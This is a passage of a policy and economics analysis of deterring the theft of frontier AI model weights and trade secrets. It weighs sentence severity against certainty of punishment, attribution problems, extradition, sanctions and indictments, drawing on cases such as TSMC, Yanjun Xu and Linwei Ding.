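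Comparing the number of thefts with the share that end in punishment would not solve the problem. Durlauf and Nagin warn that errors in counting crimes can make certainty look like a deterrent even when it has no effect. If the police miss half of all thefts in one year, theft looks rarer and the share punished looks higher, although neither has changed. Researchers on insider trading avoided this error because share prices reveal some illegal trades that nobody has prosecuted. Technology theft has no equivalent, so a country could double its sentences without learning whether the change had prevented any thefts.

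### How a long sentence can make others easier to catch

The strongest argument for severity is that a long sentence for an insider can make punishment more certain for the person who recruited her. This argument depends little on how the thief feels about a twentieth year in prison. An engineer who copies weights for a rival company knows who asked for them, and prosecutors can offer her a shorter sentence in exchange for testimony. If she faces one year at most, they have little to offer. If she faces ten and they offer three, the deal is worth 3.7 year-equivalents to her at a discount rate of 0.1.

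Suppose, again as an illustration, that prosecutors can convict the recruiter only if they first convict the engineer and she cooperates, and that her testimony secures a conviction half the time. If one in five such engineers cooperates, the recruiter's chance of punishment is 0.27 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2.7 per cent. If the threat of a long sentence persuades four in five to cooperate, the chance rises to 10.8 per cent. That difference might matter to a recruiter who is a company executive with a lot to lose.

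The TSMC case is an example of such bargaining. *Taiwan Court Hands Prison Terms In Landmark TSMC Trade Secrets Case* (Bernama, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming, and that the presiding judge attributed his lighter sentence mainly to his full confession and his help in identifying accomplices. Chen named the engineer with the borrowed password, whom prosecutors had not charged with the others in August 2025. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) reports that two colleagues who confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness received two and three years, while the engineer Chen named admitted only the bare facts and received six.

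But the ringleader gave up a helper, while the argument for leverage depends on subordinates giving up the people who directed them. There may have been nobody above Chen to name, since Tokyo Electron denied any organisational involvement. The case also doesn't show that a threat of ten years was necessary, because somebody facing four might have talked too.

Such deals help deter recruiters but weaken the deterrence of insiders. If the engineer knows in advance that cooperating can cut her sentence from ten years to three, her expected punishment falls from 3.1 year-equivalents to about 2. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile when the recruiter is an executive in the same country, but not when the recruiter is abroad and will never stand trial. The threat of a long sentence can also lead a frightened defendant to accuse someone falsely, so courts need evidence besides the testimony, such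 as messages or payments.

Severity might also help investigators, because police and prosecutors have more cases than they can pursue and the maximum penalty is one sign of which to take first. South Korea's crackdown began within a day or so of the higher fine, which fits this idea, although the government may have just decided to do both. For weight theft the benefit is probably small, because investigators would give it priority anyway.

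For people who steal know-how repeatedly, incapacitation deserves a little more weight than it received earlier. Chen Li-ming committed five separate offences over about two years, and prosecutors portrayed the missile-sensor engineer Chenguang Gong as a repeat offender too. An imprisoned engineer also can't help the buyer understand what was taken, and after several years in prison the engineer's knowledge will be out of date.

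A long sentence also expresses public condemnation. An employee who regards copying files as a minor breach of company policy might reconsider after a colleague goes to prison for years, even if she never calculates her own risk. But this effect depends on the sentences courts impose. If the law sets a high maximum but courts often suspend sentences, engineers may conclude that judges do not take the crime seriously, which is roughly the complaint in the Korean press.

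### When harsher penalties reduce the chance of conviction

In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991), the economist James Andreoni analysed juries' reluctance to convict, which Becker had also noted. Jurors who fear convicting an innocent person will demand stronger evidence when the penalty is heavier. A juror who thinks a wrongful conviction is four times as bad as letting a guilty person go should convict only when at least 80 per cent sure of guilt. If a harsher penalty makes a wrongful conviction eight times as bad, the threshold rises to 89 per cent.

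The engineer has a 0.8 probability of being convicted if she is arrested. Doubling a ten-year sentence adds 21 per cent to her expected punishment, and a fall in that probability to 0.66 would cancel the increase. If a one-year sentence became ten, the probability would have to fall to 0.42 to cancel the increase. Andreoni's effect is therefore a serious objection to making long sentences longer, but a fairly weak objection to making short sentences substantial.

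Federal juries in the United States normally do not know what sentence a defendant faces, so the effect should be limited there. Ding's jury convicted him quickly even though he faced a theoretical maximum of 175 years. Judges, who do know the possible sentence, can impose a short one instead of acquitting.

South Korea's record looks like what Andreoni would predict, with severe laws, many acquittals and many suspended terms. In 2021, courts acquitted in 20 of 33 first-instance trials under the country's industrial technology law (The Asia Business Daily, *"Strengthen Punishment Standards for Technology Leakage," FKI Submits Opinion to Supreme Court*). The government instead attributed the acquittals to prosecutors having to prove that the defendant intended to leak the secret, which they often could not do (Taipei Times, 2023). The law now requires less proof of intent, so if acquittals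 fall even though penalties have risen, the government was probably right.

### A thief with no reason to stop

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that penalties must be lower for minor crimes than for serious ones. If a minor theft already carries the maximum sentence, a thief faces no heavier sentence for a major one. Economists call the deterrent effect of the added penalty *marginal deterrence*.

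Theft from an AI company can happen in stages. An engineer might take confidential documents, then copy the weights, and finally hand them to a buyer. The harm grows at each stage, but the developer can still prevent most of it until the buyer has the weights. A flat penalty of 15 years for any theft of AI secrets would give an engineer who had already taken documents little reason not to copy the weights, and one who had copied the weights little reason to delete them and confess.

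The American system keeps some of these gradations, because the recommended sentence rises with the loss. But for a single count, the recommendation reaches the ten-year maximum at a loss of around $78 million. Prosecutors can add counts, but the maximum for each may be no higher for a thief who takes a model worth $1 billion than for one who takes an old model. This is a decent argument for reserving a higher maximum for the theft of the most valuable weights and giving much lower sentences to people who come forward before passing them on, but not for raising the minimum for everyone.

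### People who did nothing wrong

Harsher punishment also falls on people accused by mistake. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the law professor Andrew Kim examined prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. About one in five defendants with Asian names was never proved guilty of espionage or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. Convicted defendants with Chinese names also received sentences about twice as long as those with Western names. Names don't reliably show ancestry, the thefts may have differed in seriousness, and a dropped charge does not prove innocence. Still, the gap is what one would expect if investigators brought weaker cases against Asian defendants.

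The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, added to these concerns. It was started to fight economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after charging him. Frontier AI companies employ many engineers born in China, so the same mistakes could easily recur there. Even an innocent engineer can suffer most of *K* long before a trial, and a longer possible sentence adds to the engineer's fear and gives them a reason to plead guilty to a lesser charge.

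More detection can harm innocent people too. Suppose 1,000 honest employees and one thief have access to a company's systems, and the company's monitoring wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest employees each year. Even if it always flags the thief, ten of the eleven suspects will be innocent. So the risk of false accusations is not automatically a reason to prefer certainty over severity.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows when harsher penalties deter. It models applicants who fake information, such as their income on a loan application, but the trade-off is similar for theft. Someone who would gain *R* by cheating stays honest if the chance of detection, *a*, times the penalty, *F*, is at least *R*. Any combination with *aF* = *R* deters equally well, so the choice between them depends on the burden each places on other people. Each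 unit of detection costs *c* and wrongly flags *h* honest applicants. Each of those applicants loses the application and also suffers a harm of *κF*²/2, which grows with the square of the penalty.

A heavier penalty allows less detection, which saves money and leaves fewer innocent people under suspicion, but it hurts each of them more. The total cost is lowest when

*F* = √[(2/*κ*)(1 + *c*/*h*)].

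The best penalty is lower when false accusations do more damage (*κ* is large) or happen more often (*h* is large), and higher when detection is expensive. If *c* is three times *h*, the best penalty is twice what it would be if detection were free. The best penalty does not depend on the prize, *R*, so when the prize grows, the best response in the model is to increase detection and leave the penalty unchanged. This result is useful to AI companies because their models become more valuable every year, but it assumes that potential cheats know the odds and respond only to *aF*. If thieves discount later years in prison, the case for detection is even stronger.

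Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a company which does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers the opposite combination, with the heaviest penalty allowed and little detection. The company pays for monitoring, while the state pays for prisons and the wrongly accused bear their own losses. Perhaps unsurprisingly, the FKI, a South Korean business federation, asked the country's Supreme Court for tougher sentencing standards. Legislators who hear similar requests from AI developers could reasonably ask how much the developers spend on finding thieves.

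In the model, honest applicants stop applying once the risk of a false accusation is too high. Similarly, an engineer might turn down a lawful job at a competitor because she can't be sure which of her skills her old employer will call secrets, and the threat of a long prison sentence makes that uncertainty more frightening. Turning down the job would reduce her pay and slow the spread of useful ideas. This danger is much smaller for weights than for know-how, because people don't copy several terabytes of weights by accident. A heavier penalty limited to knowingly copying weights would threaten few honest people, while one covering "AI secrets" in general could make thousands of engineers nervous about changing jobs.

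## What if the thief is abroad or works for a state?

In the earlier illustration, a member of a criminal group abroad had a 1.1 per cent chance of punishment, and a state officer had a 0.14 per cent chance. When the chance is this small, a longer sentence adds very little to the expected punishment. The table gives each thief's expected punishment, converted into days in prison starting now, using a discount rate of 0.1 and leaving out informal sanctions.

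| | 10-year sentence | 20-year sentence | Endless sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a criminal group abroad | 25 days | 34 days | 39 days |
| State officer abroad | 3.3 days | 4.5 days | 5.3 days |

Doubling a ten-year sentence adds about nine days to the criminal's expected punishment and little more than one day to the officer's. For the insider, whose chance of punishment was 27 per cent, it adds more than seven months. If the criminal, like the engineer, wanted $1 million for each year-equivalent, nine days would be worth about $25,000, far less than a frontier model is worth. Doubling the chance of arrest from 10 to 20 per cent would add 25 days, which is nearly three times as much as doubling the sentence but still a weak deterrent.

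### Why arrests are rare

To try a suspect who lives abroad, a country normally needs *extradition*, in which the other country hands the suspect over. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia, and neither country extradites its own citizens. Treaties also commonly require *double criminality*, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries. Some offenders study these rules. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, by Hui, Kim and Wang, reproduces posts from a hackers' forum that discuss extradition and double criminality and include the advice "Never hack without knowing the laws".

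The thief's own government may also side with the thief. Madhani and Lee (2024) report that the United States returned four people to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024, and that Beijing said at least three of them had been held for "political purposes". According to Radio Free Asia's *Beijing tests bilateral waters with US prisoner exchange* (2024), one of the four was an intelligence officer whom an American jury had convicted of trying to steal aircraft engine designs.

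For such an officer, informal sanctions may even encourage the theft. Unlike an engineer, who risks her career by copying weights, an intelligence officer ordered to steal them risks his by refusing. He may be promoted if he succeeds, and a foreign prosecutor's accusation need not hurt him at home. The size of these rewards is unknown, but they would not have to be large to outweigh three or four days of expected imprisonment.

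### The officer who went to Belgium

The officer in the exchange was Yanjun Xu, a deputy division director in China's Ministry of State Security. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how the FBI caught him. In 2017 a GE Aviation employee accepted an invitation to speak at a Chinese university and met Xu there. The FBI then took over the employee's side of the correspondence. Xu asked for design information, and GE helped prepare a two-page document as bait. He then asked for a list of the files on the employee's laptop and proposed a meeting in Europe. On 1 April 2018 he arrived in Belgium with cash and photographs of the employee, and police arrested him.

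Belgium extradited Xu, an American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years. A prosecutor said that he would "spend decades in federal prison". But President Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024 (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*), and he went home after less than seven years in custody. At a discount rate of 0.1, that time counts as 4.9 years, compared with 8.6 for the full 20-year term. A 40-year sentence might have ended in the same prisoner exchange. If officers expect their government to bargain for them, the marginal effect of a longer sentence could be close to zero, even after an arrest.

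The case shows that an officer can be taken into custody when he has to meet a source in person, but somebody who copies weights over a network can stay at home. The arrest also depended on Xu not knowing that the FBI had found him out, so a published indictment would probably have prevented it.

An indictment can still restrict a suspect's travel. Any country friendly to the prosecutors may arrest him, which could rule out foreign holidays, conferences or a child's graduation. This requires only that the theft be detected and attributed to him, which had a probability of 16 per cent for the state officer. If prosecutors charge every officer they identify, and an officer would mind the travel restrictions as much as one month in prison, his expected loss is equivalent to almost five days in prison. That is more than the expected 3.3 days from a ten-year sentence. An officer whose employer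 already forbids private travel abroad would lose much less.

### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Besides imprisoning the thieves, the victim's government can respond to a state's theft by imposing sanctions, expelling diplomats or attacking the other state's computers. None of these requires an arrest, but the government still needs to know whom to punish. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky analyse this problem as a game between one defender and several potential attackers in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020).

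At most one attacker at a time has an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a *signal*, which stands for all the evidence about whether an attack happened and who was responsible. The signal is noisy, so the defender may miss an attack, see one that never happened (a *false alarm*) or blame the wrong attacker (*misidentification*). The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

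An attacker gains *x* from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so *x* is the gain relative to the cost of retaliation. The defender gains *y* by retaliating against the guilty attacker, but gets *y* − 1, which is a loss, if it retaliates against an innocent one. If *β* is the probability that a suspect is guilty, given the evidence, then retaliation is worthwhile when

*βy* + (1 − *β*)(*y* − 1) > 0, or *β* > 1 − *y*.

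A defender whose *y* is 0.25 therefore retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. The attacker attacks when *x* exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its chance of retaliation. Only the increase matters, because the defender might wrongly punish the attacker even if it did nothing.

The probability *β* depends on the technical evidence and on how often each suspect is likely to attack. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender has more reason to suspect it after any attack and less reason to suspect the others. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more too.

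Suppose, for example, that two states, A and B, are equally likely to have a chance to steal a model, and that the defender discovers every theft. The evidence points to the right state 80 per cent of the time and to the other state otherwise. The defender needs to be 75 per cent sure. Each state's gain *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.6.

At first, both states behave alike, so the evidence is right 80 per cent of the time and the defender always acts on it. A thief faces an 80 per cent chance of retaliation, so it steals only if the gain exceeds 0.8, as it does in half of its opportunities.

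Now suppose A's developers fall behind, a stolen model becomes much more valuable to A, and A begins to steal at every opportunity. If B's behaviour did not change, the probability that B was guilty when the evidence pointed to B would be

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.67.

That is below 75 per cent, so the defender would stop retaliating against B, and B would steal more. But the more B steals, the more credible the evidence against it. The two effects balance when B takes 75 per cent of its opportunities. The defender is then exactly 75 per cent sure when the evidence points to B, and retaliates half the time. B's risk of retaliation has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent, although neither B nor the quality of the evidence has changed. B accounts for a third of the total increase in thefts.

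Wolitzky told MIT News that "imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral." A government that automatically blames China for thefts of AI technology would give other countries cover for their own thefts, and those countries might also plant evidence against China. American officials say that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues' model predicts that attackers will most often imitate states that are already aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender readily believes evidence against them.

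### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In the model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. Better detection does too, if the newly detected attacks are no harder to attribute than those already detected. But the defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it and being unsure whom to blame, because an ambiguous case makes the evidence less convincing in other cases that look similar.

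Better detection can therefore backfire if it mostly uncovers attacks that are hard to attribute. In an example from the paper, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the suspects. Iran must be more than 75 per cent sure before it retaliates. It misses a third of each suspect's attacks. It correctly identifies all the Israeli attacks it detects, but half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Israeli. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent, and Iran retaliates against whichever suspect the evidence indicates.

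Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. Evidence against Saudi Arabia had been conclusive, but it would now be right only 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Since some Saudi attacks look Israeli, evidence against Israel is now right only 62 per cent of the time, and Iran stops acting on that too. Both countries end up attacking whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates, although it detects more attacks than before.

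A second danger is demanding too much certainty. In another of the paper's examples, the United States sees suspicious activity from North Korean servers in three-quarters of North Korean attacks, but also in a quarter of the periods without an attack. It retaliates often enough that North Korea attacks at only a quarter of its opportunities. Analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of the attacks. When they do not find it, they are more inclined to think that the activity was a false alarm. The United States is then less likely to retaliate, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

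The same could happen with the model fingerprints described earlier. If governments came to expect a fingerprint match before they responded to a theft, other good evidence, such as the intruder's tools and accounts, might no longer be enough. An intelligence service that never releases the stolen model would benefit most. Governments could avoid this by treating a match as helpful but not required, since its absence means very little when investigators can't examine the suspect's model.

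Severity looks more useful in the model than in the calculations about prison terms. If the defender gains a way to retaliate that hurts attackers more than any it already has, attacks always become less frequent. Adding a milder option can make attacks more frequent, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may use it in place of a stronger one. However, the model leaves out escalation, and attackers might not believe a government that threatened a very harsh response to the theft of a file.

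The defender also does better if it can commit in advance. Once a theft has happened, retaliation can't prevent it, so a government will be tempted to do less than it should have threatened. The best commitment concentrates extra threats on the attackers most likely to be deterred by them, who need not be the most aggressive, and may involve holding back when the evidence is ambiguous rather than responding more harshly every time. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, apply this advice to the theft of a fighter jet design where the evidence points to China but someone else could have faked it.

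*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) adds that a defender can sometimes deter an attack by signalling its ability to retaliate, even if the attacker can't verify the signal. Both models describe what rational governments would do, not how actual governments behave. Baliga and colleagues also assume that the defender wants to retaliate once it is sure enough who attacked. But a government that depends on trade with the thief's country may prefer to do nothing, even when it has no doubt who was responsible.

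### Do offenders respond to borders?

Some evidence suggests that cooperation between countries deters computer crime. The Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, commits its members to outlaw hacking and help one another investigate it. Hui, Kim and Wang studied its effect on denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to a summary from Hui's university in Hong Kong (HKUST, 2017), enforcing the convention reduced attacks by 11.8 per cent on average, and by as much as 68.7 per cent in countries that accepted all of it.

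Twelve of the 23 countries that had signed opted out of some provisions. These twelve saw no reduction in attacks, and those that would not preserve stored data for foreign investigators had more. This suggests that attackers responded more to the chance that police in different countries would work together than to the existence of a law against hacking, much as investors in the insider trading studies responded to prosecutions rather than statutes. But the comparison isn't an experiment, and countries that accept every provision may also have better police. The wide gap between 11.8 and 68.7 per cent also makes the size of the effect uncertain.

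Two of the same researchers, Wang and Kim, estimated in an earlier study, *Cyber Attacks* (2009), that joining the convention reduced the attacks originating in a country by 16 to 25 per cent. They used data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007.

Hui and colleagues found that some of the crime moved elsewhere, with attacks increasing in countries that did not enforce the convention. Png, Wang and Wang (2008), in *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, compared the number of attacks around the dates of government enforcement actions. They found only limited evidence that enforcement deterred attacks within the same country, but compelling evidence that American enforcement substantially increased attacks from other countries. Part of this increase may come from the same attackers using computers abroad, since an attack can appear to come from a country where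 the attacker does not live.

Displacement probably works differently for weight theft, because only a few companies have frontier models, whereas someone who wants to knock a website offline can choose among millions of targets. Better protection in one country might push thieves towards a less careful developer elsewhere, but only if such a developer exists. Thieves can change location more easily than they can change targets. A criminal group can recruit in, or move to, a country that doesn't cooperate with foreign police, and several large countries remain outside the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The convention had 78 members by January 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025), but China and Russia were not among them.

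There is also little reason to expect the results for denial-of-service attacks to apply to intelligence services. The attackers in these studies seem to have responded to money, since Png and colleagues found more attacks when American unemployment was higher. Unemployment would hardly affect a salaried officer following orders.

### Whom the law can still reach

A foreign operation often depends on people the police can arrest. Xu recruited Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, to collect information on potential recruits, and a federal jury convicted Ji. Xu also had sources inside a French engine manufacturer's Chinese plant and directed one to put malware on a visiting French colleague's laptop.

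In the earlier illustration, a recruited insider is almost 200 times as likely to be punished as the officer who recruits her, but a state can weaken the threat of punishment by promising to get her out of the country before anyone notices the theft. If this escape plan reduces the probability of custody from 0.7 to 0.1, her chance of punishment falls from 27 to about 4 per cent, and doubling a ten-year sentence adds only about a month of expected punishment. Quick detection therefore matters even more when a state is involved, because it may be the only way to catch the insider before she leaves.

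Intermediaries are harder to arrest but often need banks, customers or partners in other countries. In February 2026 the United States used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the first time, against the Russian broker Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The case concerned trade secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). A broker who sells to many clients may lose more from such exposure than a thief who sells once. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the thief or the beneficiary is overseas, and sanctions offer a way around this problem.

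In October, the State Department used the same law against five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding: his start-up Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan early funding for a stake, and that China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in these entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

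Sanctioning an investor makes sense as a deterrent because an established fund has more to lose than a start-up built on stolen documents. Other funds may now ask founders where their technology came from. But the effect depends on how much American money a firm needs, and sanctions might barely affect a company financed entirely in China. Sanctions also require less proof than a conviction and no jury trial, which makes some punishment more certain but mistakes more likely.

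An even milder response is to publish an accusation. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also describes how the companies concealed their requests and recommends defences. It concerns copied behaviour, not stolen weights, and imposes no penalty. Its main practical benefit is probably to help developers recognise and block the requests. Any deterrent effect would have to come from lost customers or partners abroad, so it should be stronger for a company with a large international business.

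### Are charges worth bringing without an arrest?

Supporters of charging foreign hackers argue that an indictment has consequences for the hackers and helps to establish what governments should not do. It sets out what prosecutors say they could prove in court, which makes it easier for allies to join in. In one case, the Justice Department unsealed charges against seven China-based hackers on the same day that the US Treasury announced sanctions, the State Department offered rewards for information and Britain imposed matching sanctions (NE Herald's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure* lists the measures). An indictment also treats the act as a crime by named people, which may carry less risk of escalation than treating it as an act of war. *Paradigms for Addressing Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) examines that choice.

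Critics answer that charges without arrests show other hackers they are unlikely to be punished, because each new indictment draws attention to how many earlier defendants still live comfortably at home. A bipartisan group of US senators made a related complaint in a letter that Baliga and colleagues quote, calling the lack of clear consequences for cyberattacks an "open invitation" to continue.

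Indictments that don't lead to arrests can deter potential thieves or reassure them, depending on what they already believe. Suppose a foreign hacker thinks investigators would identify him 20 per cent of the time and arrest him in 5 per cent of those cases, so his overall chance of arrest is 1 per cent. After reading about several indictments, he raises the first estimate to 40 per cent and lowers the second to 1 per cent. He now thinks he is twice as likely to be identified, but his estimated chance of arrest has fallen to 0.4 per cent. The indictments would deter him only if he cares enough about being exposed. A private contractor who hopes to work or study abroad may well care, but a career officer may be proud of a foreign indictment.

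No study appears to have measured whether such indictments reduce theft. The argument for them is more convincing when they come with sanctions or other losses that the suspect will feel. If officials use an indictment on its own to avoid a stronger response, it might even be the kind of mild option that weakens deterrence in Baliga and colleagues' model. Prosecutors also have to decide when to make charges public. Secret charges can lead to an arrest if the suspect still travels, as Xu did, but they can't warn anyone else. Once a suspect has stopped travelling, prosecutors have much less to lose by publishing the charges.
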